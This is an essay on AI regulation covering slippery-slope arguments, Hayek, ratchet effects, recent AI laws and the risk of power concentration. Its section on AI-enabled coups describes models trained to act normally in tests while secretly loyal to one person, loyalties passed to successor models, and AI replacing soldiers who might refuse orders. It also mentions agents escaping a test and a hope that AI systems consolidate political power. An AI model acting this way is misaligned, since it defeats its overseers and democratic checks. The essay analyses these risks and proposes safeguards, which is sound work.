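| A ban on using open-weight models that people already have | Anyone who might have a copy | Home computers matter from the first day |

A licensing system can stop regulating older capabilities and focus on the newest ones, so it can still work as training gets cheaper. It would fail only if some fixed level of capability were too dangerous for anyone to have. People who believe such a level exists need a cap on capability, and the cap needs either an end date or a ban on research.

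A pause of about five years seems possible with inspectors in data centres and chip factories and no monitoring of home computers. A 20-year pause would put a whole scientific field under restrictions similar to those on nuclear weapons research. Beyond 20 years, Barnett's prediction becomes convincing, unless governments also stopped chips from getting cheaper or manufacturers built privacy-preserving limits into ordinary computers before those computers became dangerous.

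A government that started late would have less time. If the dangerous capability already cost only $10 million when the cap began, a small company could afford it in under two years. If somebody had already published the trained model, officials would have to choose between searching people's computers and relying on defences that work even when criminals have the model.

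## Whether limited rules grow into despotic ones

Someone can accept that a chip register is harmless today and still oppose it for fear of what later governments would do with it. The law professor Eugene Volokh takes such fears seriously in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later do something you oppose.

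The usual reply to slippery-slope arguments is that a society able to stop now will be able to stop later. Volokh answers that different people will be deciding then. A legislator who votes for a register can't choose what her successors do with it, however clear the line between a register and a surveillance system seems to her. But he also says slippery-slope arguments can't settle every question. People accept police departments, even though some countries' police have gone on to run police states. A critic of AI rules therefore needs to explain how one step would lead to the next.

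### How one rule leads to another

A rule can make the next rule cheaper. Volokh imagines a vote on putting cameras on street lamps. A fifth of voters want no cameras, a fifth want cameras without face recognition, and three-fifths want cameras with it. Suppose 30% of each group that wants cameras thinks they cost too much. Cameras with face recognition would get 42% of the vote and fail, but plain cameras would get 56% and pass. Once the government has paid for the cameras, cost no longer matters, and face recognition passes with 60% even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

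A bare list of data centres would save a future government a little research. The optical taps in Plan A would save it much more work, because it could start reading what people ask AI without installing anything new. A register can also lower legal barriers. If Congress later banned private ownership of AI chips, a record that somebody had bought 64 of them would help the police get a search warrant. Volokh considers six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation, and finds only two fairly plausible, both of which involve registration making confiscation easier to carry out. Confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, though he admits that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it.

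Evasion can also lead to harsher rules. In Volokh's example, some voters would rather keep marijuana legal but think an ignored law is worse than a strict one. A harshly enforced ban gets 50% of the vote, short of the 55% he assumes any change needs. A mild ban gets 60%, and once it has passed, harsh enforcement gets 60% too. This fits a cap on AI training very well. MIRI's draft treaty already adds a ban on research, to stop people from evading its cap with methods that need less computing power.

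A moderate rule may also be too hard to apply. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, the Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because judges found the test so difficult. Officials who couldn't tell recursive self-improvement from ordinary programming might extend a ban on the first to cover both, or drop the ban altogether.

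People's attitudes may also change, because they tend to assume an existing law has a good reason behind it. After a decade of licences, they might see training a model as a privilege that officials grant. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted to ban all guns, hoped for this kind of change. He called a ban on assault weapons "purely symbolic" and said its purpose was to prepare the public for confiscation, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*. Congress passed such a ban in 1994, but it expired in 2004 and no confiscation followed.

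Small extensions of a rule may attract little opposition. In 1993 a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, defended a rule about cigarette machines by saying there was no "slippery slope" towards banning smoking in public places. The official's commission later banned smoking in public places, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments*, though many people welcome that ban. An AI regulator could similarly lower a compute threshold gradually.

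Regulation can also reduce the number of people who oppose it. Suppose half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half favour it by 75% to 25%. The ban fails, with 52.5% against. If tedious safety classes reduce gun owners to 40% of voters, the ban passes with 53% in favour, although neither group has changed its views. Licences that drove out small AI developers could likewise remove some of the people most likely to resist stricter rules, while the regulator's staff would depend on the rules for their jobs.

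Finally, a victory makes a movement look strong, so legislators become more reluctant to oppose its next proposal. Volokh therefore thinks it can be reasonable to distrust a small measure from people who openly want a much bigger one. By that reasoning, an opponent of a ban on superintelligence could be warier of an audit law if MIRI promoted it than if AEI did. But a new rule can also energise its opponents or disappoint its supporters, which makes the next rule less likely.

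### What Hayek argued

Critics of regulation often cite Hayek, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), but his argument there was about governments that run the whole economy according to a single plan. The plan must specify what everyone produces, and people who agree that there should be a plan won't agree on its contents. Hayek compares them to a group who commit to a journey before choosing a destination. Parliament can't agree on a plan, so frustrated voters let experts decide. The plan also determines which jobs exist and what people can buy, so whoever controls it has enormous power. Decent people hesitate to use that power, which helps ruthless people rise to the top.

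Hayek accepted a good deal of government. He wanted the state to protect people from severe poverty and, according to the Cato Institute, to help prevent monopolies and deal with harm to third parties. In The Road to Serfdom, he wrote that governments could ban poisonous substances, or require precautions in their use, without undermining competition. A safety test for frontier AI is much closer to those rules than to a plan for the economy, since voters need to agree only that certain models are too dangerous. His argument against planning would become relevant if officials began rationing computing power among hospitals, film studios and political campaigns, especially once AI did most of the work in the economy.

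He did think the state could take over gradually. Once it directly controlled more than half of national income, as he said German authorities did in 1928, it would indirectly control almost all economic life. Figures in *Government Growth*, by the economic historian Robert Higgs, make this doubtful. Swedish government spending reached 60.1% of GDP in 1980 and 64.1% in 1996, and Sweden kept its free elections, private companies and independent newspapers. Much of that money went on pensions and benefits, which people could spend as they liked, so the state controlled a smaller share of the economy than these percentages.

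Hayek's later books come closer to the usual slippery slope argument. In 1960 he warned that reformers might add one control after another until they had established central planning without meaning to. According to The National Interest's *Hayek's Slippery Slope*, he wrote in 1976 that the outcome of the welfare state "tends to be very much the same" as that of socialism. Critics replied that the failures of central planning don't show that milder policies lead to it. In *Hayek on Socialism and on the Welfare State*, Caldwell (2010) defends the original argument but thinks it's too early to judge the later one.

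### Testing the argument across countries

Nobody can test Hayek's 1944 argument properly. Caldwell points out that a test would require a democracy that voted to nationalise production, and he knows of none. The Soviet Union and Cuba fit Hayek's description of life under planning, but neither adopted planning through elections.

Lawson and Clark (2010), in *Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom*, tested a related idea, held by Hayek and the economist Milton Friedman, that political freedom requires economic freedom. In data for up to 123 countries going back to 1970, relatively few countries combined high political freedom with low economic freedom, and such cases became rarer over time.

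This supports Hayek's view that democracy and a state-run economy don't go together, but it is weak evidence about AI rules, because a country can score well for economic freedom and still inspect its airlines and nuclear plants. The cause may also run the other way. *Regime Stability and Economic Freedom* (2015) suggests that political competition pushes rulers towards better economic institutions, and that checks and balances make it harder for interest groups to enrich themselves through politics. Reinarts, Benzecry and Smith (2023) found in *You Have Nothing to Lose but Your Chains?* that such results depend on how researchers define capitalism and political freedom.

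In *Hayek's Slippery Slope, the Stability of the Mixed Economy*, Alves and Meadowcroft tested whether countries that combine markets with heavy state intervention drift into totalitarianism. They found that these mixed economies have been remarkably stable, while laissez-faire and totalitarian systems have tended not to last. They call their evidence conclusive, which is too strong for a few decades of history, but the evidence does count against any general tendency for regulation to end in tyranny. It can't rule out a slide into totalitarianism under new conditions, such as very cheap surveillance.

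### Emergencies and the ratchet

Governments might grow in sudden jumps. Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American federal government grew mainly through the two world wars and the Great Depression. Each time, it took on new powers and later gave up many, but not all, of them. Higgs calls this a ratchet effect. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. According to the Mercatus Center, a crisis isn't enough by itself, because the ideas people hold at the time can either restrain the government or encourage it to expand.

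The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe how large a government would have been without a crisis. In a 2011 interview quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021), Higgs said that government shrinks after a crisis, but not to that size. Higgs's own figures also show that governments grow for other reasons. Sweden fought in neither world war, yet its government spending rose from 10.4% of GDP in 1913 to 64.1% in 1996, while America's rose from 7.5% to 32.4%.

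Econlib gives American surveillance after September 2001 as a recent example of the ratchet, and it fits well. The National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom and when. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed this in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. But Section 702, enacted in 2008, still let the agency collect foreigners' messages, including those exchanged with Americans, without individual warrants. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

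The COVID-19 pandemic fits this pattern much less well. Governors ordered people to stay at home in 2020, and Econlib saw "grounds for pessimism" about whether governments would give up their new powers. But the orders ended, a federal judge struck down the mask rule for aircraft in 2022, and the national emergency ended in 2023. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws permanently weakening public health powers by September 2021, leaving them with less authority than before the crisis. Federal spending, however, stayed above its pre-pandemic level.

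### What has happened to AI rules

If regulation only ever grew, AI rules should have become steadily stricter. Since 2023 they have moved in both directions.

| Rule | What happened |
|---|---|
| Federal reporting duty for models above 10²⁶ operations | President Biden ordered it in 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California safety law | The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed a disclosure law in 2025 |
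| New York and Illinois safety laws | Both states passed disclosure rules, and Illinois added audits |
| Colorado AI law | Legislators replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026 |
| American controls on AI chip exports | Officials dropped a worldwide licensing scheme in 2025, then moved to close the overseas rental loophole in November 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Lawmakers postponed them by 12 to 16 months |
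| EU list of banned uses | Lawmakers added AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material |

The same EU law postponed the high-risk duties and extended the bans. The new dates for the duties are December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Voluntary limits have weakened too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge was never regulation, so this isn't evidence of whether laws grow, but it suggests that companies find it hard to keep restraints their rivals don't share.

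Three years is too short to rule out a gradual move to despotism. If AI rules had a one in thirty chance of leading to despotism each year, the chance of seeing none in three years would still be about 90%. It makes more sense to look for intermediate steps, such as falling thresholds or inspections of ordinary users. So far there is little sign of either in America. The FRONTIER Act would use the same threshold as Biden's order, and the state safety laws cover developers, not their customers.

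But official power over AI can grow while the written rules get weaker, as the informal pressure on developers since the Claude Fable ban shows. A ratchet might also need a bigger crisis than the break-in at Hugging Face, which led the White House to seek only a voluntary accord.

### Safeguards, and whether they hold

Fear that a rule will lead to stricter ones can defeat it, even when most people would otherwise support it. Volokh calls this the "slippery slope inefficiency", and it gives supporters of AI regulation a reason to want limits on that regulation. The table matches each mechanism with a possible safeguard.

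| How a rule might grow | Possible safeguard in an AI law |
|---|---|
| The next step becomes cheap | Record who owns chips but not what they run, and install no equipment that could read it |
| Evasion leads to harsher enforcement | Require a new vote and a court warrant before inspecting homes |
| A moderate rule is hard to apply | Define the forbidden work narrowly and let companies appeal to the courts |
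| People get used to the rule | Publish regular independent reviews of whether it works |
| Small extensions pass unnoticed | Let thresholds change only by statute, and give the law an expiry date |
| Regulators gain from expansion | Separate the inspectors from the office that sets the rules |
| One victory builds momentum | Give each side something, as the House draft did by joining federal rules to limits on state laws |

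An expiry date, or sunset clause, requires legislators to vote again if they want to keep a law, but they may simply renew it. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly and then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The assault weapons ban expired on schedule because it had strong and well-organised opponents. Technology companies might oppose an AI pause in the same way, whereas a little-noticed monitoring power might not face such opposition.

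Courts work best when the people affected know what is happening and can take part. The special court that approves intelligence surveillance usually hears only from the government. It rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, though officials may have withdrawn or changed some weak ones first. After Snowden's disclosures, campaigners sued in the ordinary courts, and in 2015 an appeals court held that the phone surveillance programme was illegal. A company that can challenge an AI inspector in open court is therefore much better protected than one bound by a secret order.

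Volokh suggested in 2003 that a constitutional right to own guns might make modest gun laws easier to pass, because owners would have less reason to fear confiscation. The Supreme Court recognised an individual right in 2008 and struck down Washington's handgun ban. The city still registers guns, so registration need not lead to confiscation. But gun-rights groups kept opposing registration elsewhere, and in 2022 the Court used the same right to overturn New York's rules on carrying guns. Volokh had warned that a new right could itself expand. A right to compute might similarly protect home computers at first and later make data centres hard to regulate.

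Independent inspectors can expose abuses if the government leaves them in place. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found no case in which the government's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the programme the following year. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the board's members, leaving it without a quorum.

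Legal limits on the use of data can fail in an emergency. American law kept census answers confidential until Congress lifted the protection in 1942. The next year, the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living in Washington, D.C.

Technical limits are harder to reverse quickly. Since 1986, federal law has barred officials from building a national gun register out of dealers' records, and the agency that traces guns keeps millions of records in a form that staff can't search by name. A 2016 government audit found that two of the four databases it examined had broken a related restriction at some point, but there is still no national register. The equivalent for AI would be inspection equipment that can report how many chips a data centre is running but can't read users' queries.

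## Whether power concentrates more with rules or without them

Many supporters and opponents of AI regulation share a fear that a few people will rule everyone else and nobody will be able to remove them. Opponents expect those people to be officials with powers over AI, while supporters expect them to be company heads, generals or a president using AI that nobody else could check.

### Seizing power without anyone's help

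In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. He needed the soldiers to act quickly, but many held back, and legislators got into the building and voted against the decree. Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it.

Rulers have always depended on other people to fight, spy and collect taxes, and those people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do these jobs, a very small group or even one person might seize power, including in an established democracy.

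A head of state could openly prepare to seize power by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems, perhaps for the legitimate reason that they were cheaper and better at the work. If the systems obeyed him personally instead of the law, nobody would be left to refuse his order to arrest the legislature.

The head of an AI company would have to be more secretive. He could train the company's models to behave normally in tests while remaining loyal to him, and then sell them to the army. Because AI systems help build their successors, a hidden loyalty could also pass from one generation of models to the next. Or a few insiders could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, design weapons and break into computers better than anyone else.

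The plotters wouldn't need to match a whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because other units stayed out of the fight. The plotters could also avoid fighting by using their advantages to win elections and then weaken the courts and the press, as elected autocrats have done without AI.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how AI companies could also gain power without anyone planning it. Companies use their most capable systems internally, and these could give them intelligence analysis and cyberweapons as good as a state's, without a state's democratic checks. If the government came to rely on such systems for critical operations, the company that supplied them would gain power over it.

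The same thing could happen between countries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that when growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone is on the same path. Suppose country A is one year ahead of country B. If economies double every 24 years, A's economy is about 3% larger than B's. If they double every year, the same one-year lead makes A's economy twice as large, and if they double every three months, 16 times as large.

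Such a regime might also last. Caplan thought that leaders' deaths had softened earlier totalitarian states, but such deaths might matter less if a dictator's AI systems could go on terrorizing people indefinitely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

The argument needs AI that can do nearly everything soldiers and officials do and that reliably obeys the plotters. No army is close to having AI that capable. In July 2026 OpenAI couldn't keep its own agents inside a test, so a coup that relied on similar agents might go wrong in ways the plotters hadn't imagined. But companies are working hard to make their models more obedient, for good reasons, and success would make this kind of coup easier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably demands that anyone who predicts disaster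 from concentrated power explain why the usual means of correcting it would fail. Davidson and colleagues explain well why soldiers' refusal to follow orders would no longer be a check, but it is less clear why rival companies and foreign governments would stand by.

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside groups. They also want principles limiting how governments use advanced AI, and want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. They don't conclude that the state should take over AI. In 2024 Hadshar and Davidson had already argued against merging the West's leading AI projects into one, largely because it would concentrate power.

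### Krier's objection to Plan A

Séb Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind and used to be head of regulation at the British government's Office for AI. In July 2026 he published nine objections to Plan A. The AI Futures Project quoted and answered them in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026).

Krier accepts that it is bad for a few companies to hold too much power, but says the remedy isn't to "simply switch the actor who gets the reins". He says the worst horrors of the past mostly depended on "the machinery of the state", and he thinks Plan A would build more of it. Taps on data-centre networks and the ability to shut down 90% of training compute would be useful to a repressive government, and he finds the plan's discussion of abuse unpersuasive. The inspections are designed to catch somebody breaking the deal, so they would do little about a government that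 kept to the deal and spied on its citizens.

History mostly supports Krier, though companies with armies have behaved very badly. By 1803 the East India Company had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army, and it ruled much of India for the benefit of its shareholders. Parliament gradually brought the company under control, and the Crown took over its territory in 1858. That ended the company's rule but gave Indians very little power over their government, which is what Krier says happens when power moves from a firm to a state.

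The AI Futures Project replied that Krier underestimates what governments can already do. The American government can see what happens in data centres if it wants to. The president can use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interest of national defence, to commandeer a company, or use export controls to stop it selling a model. "How exactly is Plan A giving them more power than they already have?" the project asked. It argued that the network taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what only American officials can see now. Officials would also find it harder to bully a company, because outsiders could check whether its model was really more dangerous than its competitors'.

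The temporary ban on Claude Fable supports part of this reply, since officials imposed it without any Plan A. But a power that officials must fight to use is weaker than one already in place. A reader of the reply objected that using the existing powers uses up a lot of a president's political capital, and that he might lose in court. The blogger Dave Friedman similarly argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president can't simply command the industry, because companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, and courts decide disputes about property and the constitution.

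How much the transparency would spread power depends on what people could see. Plan A would publish nearly all the code for training models, but one of its supporters acknowledged in the discussion that most of the training data would remain in a closed database, which only AI systems could fully audit. The AI Futures Project prefers publishing code to publishing trained parameters because nobody can yet learn much from inspecting the parameters. Another reader would rather have the parameters because more of the existing methods for examining a model's workings need them. A model's secret loyalties might not be visible in the code, and the plan's ban on new open-weight models would keep the public from looking for them in the trained parameters.

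Publishing how a model was trained also does not show what an intelligence agency does with it afterwards. Krier questions whether the plan reflects an understanding of how the Chinese state works, since it assumes the public there will see what regulators are doing and why. Friedman adds that the plan ignores the chance that AI will further concentrate power in China's ruling party.

In the same discussion, the supporter conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a drawback for anyone who expects them to misuse it. He defended the plan as the least centralised version available. For example, it would limit some things by letting companies trade permits instead of having officials decide who gets what.

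Krier works for an AI lab that has a lot to lose from Plan A, and he jokes that of course an "evil lab employee" would object. But he says a carefully designed regulator can be effective, and he supports precautions against a narrow set of risks such as biological weapons. For most other problems, he would rather societies relied on trial and error, with many competing institutions. Ramez Naam calls Plan A "profoundly authoritarian" in its effects, though not its intentions. He does support outside audits and more transparency.

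Krier thinks people's reactions to such plans depend on whether they most fear AIs, companies or governments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks they depend mainly on whether people expect superintelligence. Mowshowitz seems right about this dispute. If AI remains a tool that people use at work, the government will still have the army and the police, so it is the obvious thing to fear. But if AI could replace the army and the police, whoever controlled the AI would have the powers of a government, whatever their legal status.

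### What governments already do with AI

The clearest case of state abuse so far comes from Xinjiang, in western China, where police have used a system that combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and officials' reports on residents. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered one of its apps in 2019 and found that it flagged people for behavior such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. According to Chinese documents that journalists published the same year, the system identified 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (about 64%) to "education and training" camps and criminally detained another 706.

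This is the strongest example of AI, or something close to it, changing the answer to one of the five questions about totalitarianism. The police were punishing people for what they might become, and they apparently needed only quite simple rules for sorting data to do it. Better AI would make the same practice cheaper and harder to escape.

Facial recognition also seems to help the Chinese authorities prevent protest. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in "AI-tocracy" (2023) that local governments bought more of it after unrest, and that the purchases made later unrest less likely. The companies that won these contracts then developed more new software, some of it for commercial customers. In that case a government's wish for control helped the AI industry grow, so the regulating state and the free market were not opposed.

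Democracies buy such systems too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that they have significantly increased their investment in AI surveillance. In 2019 the political scientist Steven Feldstein counted at least 75 countries using AI for surveillance, including about half of the advanced democracies. Many of those uses, such as smart traffic cameras, are benign, and a country can own the equipment without abusing it.

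America's legal limits on surveillance apply mainly to how officials collect information. Police usually need a warrant to get someone's location records from a phone company, as the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). But agencies have bought similar data from brokers without a warrant. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has pointed out that much of what AI makes possible isn't surveillance under American law, because officials would only be analysing information they had bought or already held.

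This gap mattered less when people had to do the analysis. If reading one person's records took an hour, covering 260 million American adults once a year would take about 130,000 full-time analysts. If an AI system could do it for ten cents a person, it would cost $26 million, which a federal agency could spend without attracting much attention. These figures are invented, but they show how a legal power could become very intrusive without any change in the law.

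This gap led to a dispute in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while the company insisted on contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. "Any lawful purpose" is a weak limit because the law permits so much analysis. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, and the company went to court. For a while, a private firm's contract was protecting Americans' privacy where no statute did. It is good that the firm could refuse, but another firm can accept, and OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

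None of these governments needed AI safety regulation to gain these powers. That supports Krier's view that states are dangerous, and also the AI Futures Project's view that states already have much of the power he wants to deny them. Leaving AI companies unregulated wouldn't take that power away.

### The plan next door

A critic of Plan A raised an objection that applies to any attempt to disperse power by agreement. The critic argued that for any plan that would make AI safe and keep power widely spread, there is a nearly identical plan that makes AI equally safe but lets the people carrying it out keep the power. Those people would prefer the second plan, and they are the ones who decide. America and China, for example, could adopt everything in Plan A except the privacy guarantee for people who use AI. The critic compared ordinary citizens to someone who hopes that several powerful AIs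 will compete for human allies, when the AIs could make a deal with one another instead.

Kokotajlo replied that concentration is a matter of degree, and that a group of several governments would be much less bad than one global dictator, especially if transparency helped some of them remain democracies. He conceded that advanced AI tends to concentrate power by default, and that resisting this will be very hard. 1a3orn, the blogger who criticised the plan's privacy guarantee, doubted that democracies other than America would have much say, because China wouldn't accept a system in which they could outvote it.

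The objection is good but proves less than it appears to. Every constitutional government is a small change away from one in which the president ignores the courts. Constitutions survive when enough people would notice that change and could impose serious consequences for it. By this standard, some parts of Plan A are stronger than others. If America secretly trained a forbidden model, China would have the means and motive to respond. China would have no such motive if America broke the privacy guarantee, and the citizens might never find out.

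The critic thought that only a complete halt to AI development could avoid the problem, but a halt could also concentrate power if a government shut down every private laboratory and kept a secret one for itself. The government would then have no competitors, and the public would have no published research to judge its work by. Keeping a secret laboratory would be harder if rivals enforced the halt by inspecting one another, though they would have to inspect military sites as well.

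*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes a 2026 online conversation in which antra, a researcher from Anima Labs, argues that carefully prepared plans will "get eaten by professional political operators" once people are frightened. Antra gives even odds, at best, that a law passed after an AI incident would be good, and expects a bad one to do permanent damage. The author, who initially supported a pause, became warier of it, but replied that politicians are even more likely to make a mess if nobody has prepared a plan before the crisis. He has a point, since politicians will presumably respond to a crisis either way.

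Antra also makes a point that most of this debate misses, which is that AI already helps politicians with analysis and forecasting, and those with better access could use it against rivals in their own party. A ruler might therefore gain an advantage through AI well before anybody builds robot soldiers. However, antra's best hope is for benevolent AI systems to enter politics, possibly fronted by the company that made them, and consolidate enough power to improve how decisions are made. Even if those systems were benevolent, people would have to take the company's word for it, and the first steps would look exactly like the coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

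### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to avoid choosing between powerful companies and powerful governments. In 2023 he proposed "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised) accelerationism, as an alternative to effective accelerationism. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over them. Zvi quotes Buterin's list, which includes cryptography, secure and open hardware, mathematical proofs that software is correct, defences against pandemics, and reliable supplies of food.

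The main attraction is that these things would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives. Buterin says he doesn't know whether it will. If he were confident that AI was a normal technology, he would side with Plan A's critics. If he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030, he would be closer to supporting Plan A, which he calls naive, though he thinks every other option would be even more naive. He also complains that people who call the plan a threat to freedom seem oddly unafraid that superintelligence itself would concentrate power.

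For d/acc to be enough by itself, defence must be able to keep up with attack without a central authority to organise it. Software shows why this is difficult. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 serious flaws, and its engineers have a 99% chance of finding each one before an attacker does. They have only a 37% chance of finding all 100 first. If better AI tools raise the figure for each flaw to 99.9%, the engineers' chance of finding all 100 first rises to 90%. Once they fix a flaw, other hospitals can copy the repair at almost no cost, so defenders might eventually win. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe similarly suggested in "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019) that more investment on both sides may help attackers at first and defenders later, once the defenders can cover every gap.

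Defenders look worse off in biology. Somebody who made a dangerous virus could release it within weeks, but fitting better air filters in millions of buildings would take years, and many owners wouldn't pay for filters that mainly protect visitors. Governments could subsidise the filters without watching anyone, which makes this a good use of public money, but the work would have to be finished before an attack.

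D/acc also assumes that the attacker isn't overwhelmingly more capable than everyone else. Encryption protects dissidents from a police force that can't break it, but it doesn't help much once the police come to arrest them. A company or state far ahead of its rivals in weapons could overpower them even if their computers were well protected. Zvi therefore thinks Buterin's technologies are worth having but won't be enough if superintelligence comes, and says Buterin realises this.

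Buterin accepts one kind of central control. In a January 2025 essay he suggested, as a last resort, that large AI chips could be made to stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so whoever controlled this switch could stop AI everywhere but couldn't stop only their enemies. Buterin praises Plan A's mutual off switches for a similar reason. Such a switch is much harder to abuse than a licensing office that can approve one company and refuse another. It could still do enormous damage, especially to the countries that depended most on AI.

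He also proposes a bargain in which the two sides agree now on a list of warning signs, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur by a set date. People who think the danger is exaggerated should be willing to agree, because they expect the warning signs never to appear. Zvi likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would honour it, since people have already crossed many supposed red lines. A legislature could partly solve this by writing the triggers into a statute, although a later legislature could repeal it. More seriously, a secret loyalty or a quiet concentration of power in one office might not set off any of the triggers.

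### Rules that bind governments

Whether regulation concentrates power depends a great deal on what it regulates. The table gives rough judgements about several rules.

| Rule | Power of AI companies | Power of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish how they train models and what the models may refuse | Falls | Falls slightly, because officials find it harder to ask for secret favours |
| Independent auditors look for hidden loyalties | Falls | Falls if they also examine military models, otherwise unchanged |
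| Officials license each frontier model | Falls, but large firms may gain over small ones | Rises, especially if refusals need no public reason |
| Inspectors tap data-centre networks | Falls | Rises a lot |
| International bodies can halt all large chips or none | Falls | Rises, but nobody can use it selectively |
| Police need a warrant to run AI analysis on bought data | Unchanged | Falls |
| The army buys AI from several suppliers and requires it to obey the law | Falls | Falls for whoever is in command |

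Most of the laws passed so far do little to limit how governments use AI. The American state laws cover only developers. The EU's AI Act limits some police uses of AI but exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the systems people staging a coup would be most likely to use. When the companies signed the White House accord, the president made no matching promise about his own use of AI.

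A few proposals would fill the gaps. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped American police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill restricted only buying, so officials could still have used AI to analyse records the government already held. A stronger law would require officials to get a warrant for any analysis that builds a detailed picture of somebody's life. That would also answer Ball's point without requiring anyone to inspect an AI company.

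Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in "Law-Following AI" (2025) that AI agents should refuse to break the law for the people they work for, and that governments should have to use such agents for their most important work. A soldier may refuse an order to fire on a peaceful crowd, and is legally expected to. Giving the order to a machine shouldn't make it easier to carry out. The hard part is deciding whose reading of the law the machine should follow. It offers little protection against the president if it accepts whatever the president's lawyers tell it, but if it relies on its own reading, whoever trained it gains a quiet veto over the army. In the most extreme cases, such as an order to detain legislators, it could be made to wait for a court ruling.

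Buying from several suppliers would help guard against secret loyalties. If each supplier had a 2% chance of selling the army disloyal systems, and a coup needed the systems of at least two suppliers out of three, the chance of a successful plot would fall from 2% with a single supplier to about 0.12%. This assumes the suppliers don't copy from one another or share a disloyal engineer. Having several suppliers would not protect against a president whom all three had openly agreed to obey, so the army would need both rules.

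Legislators would have to pass such rules early, while the government still needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers to cooperate and these people can insist on limits to its power. Once AI systems do most of their work, officials would have much less reason to accept limits.
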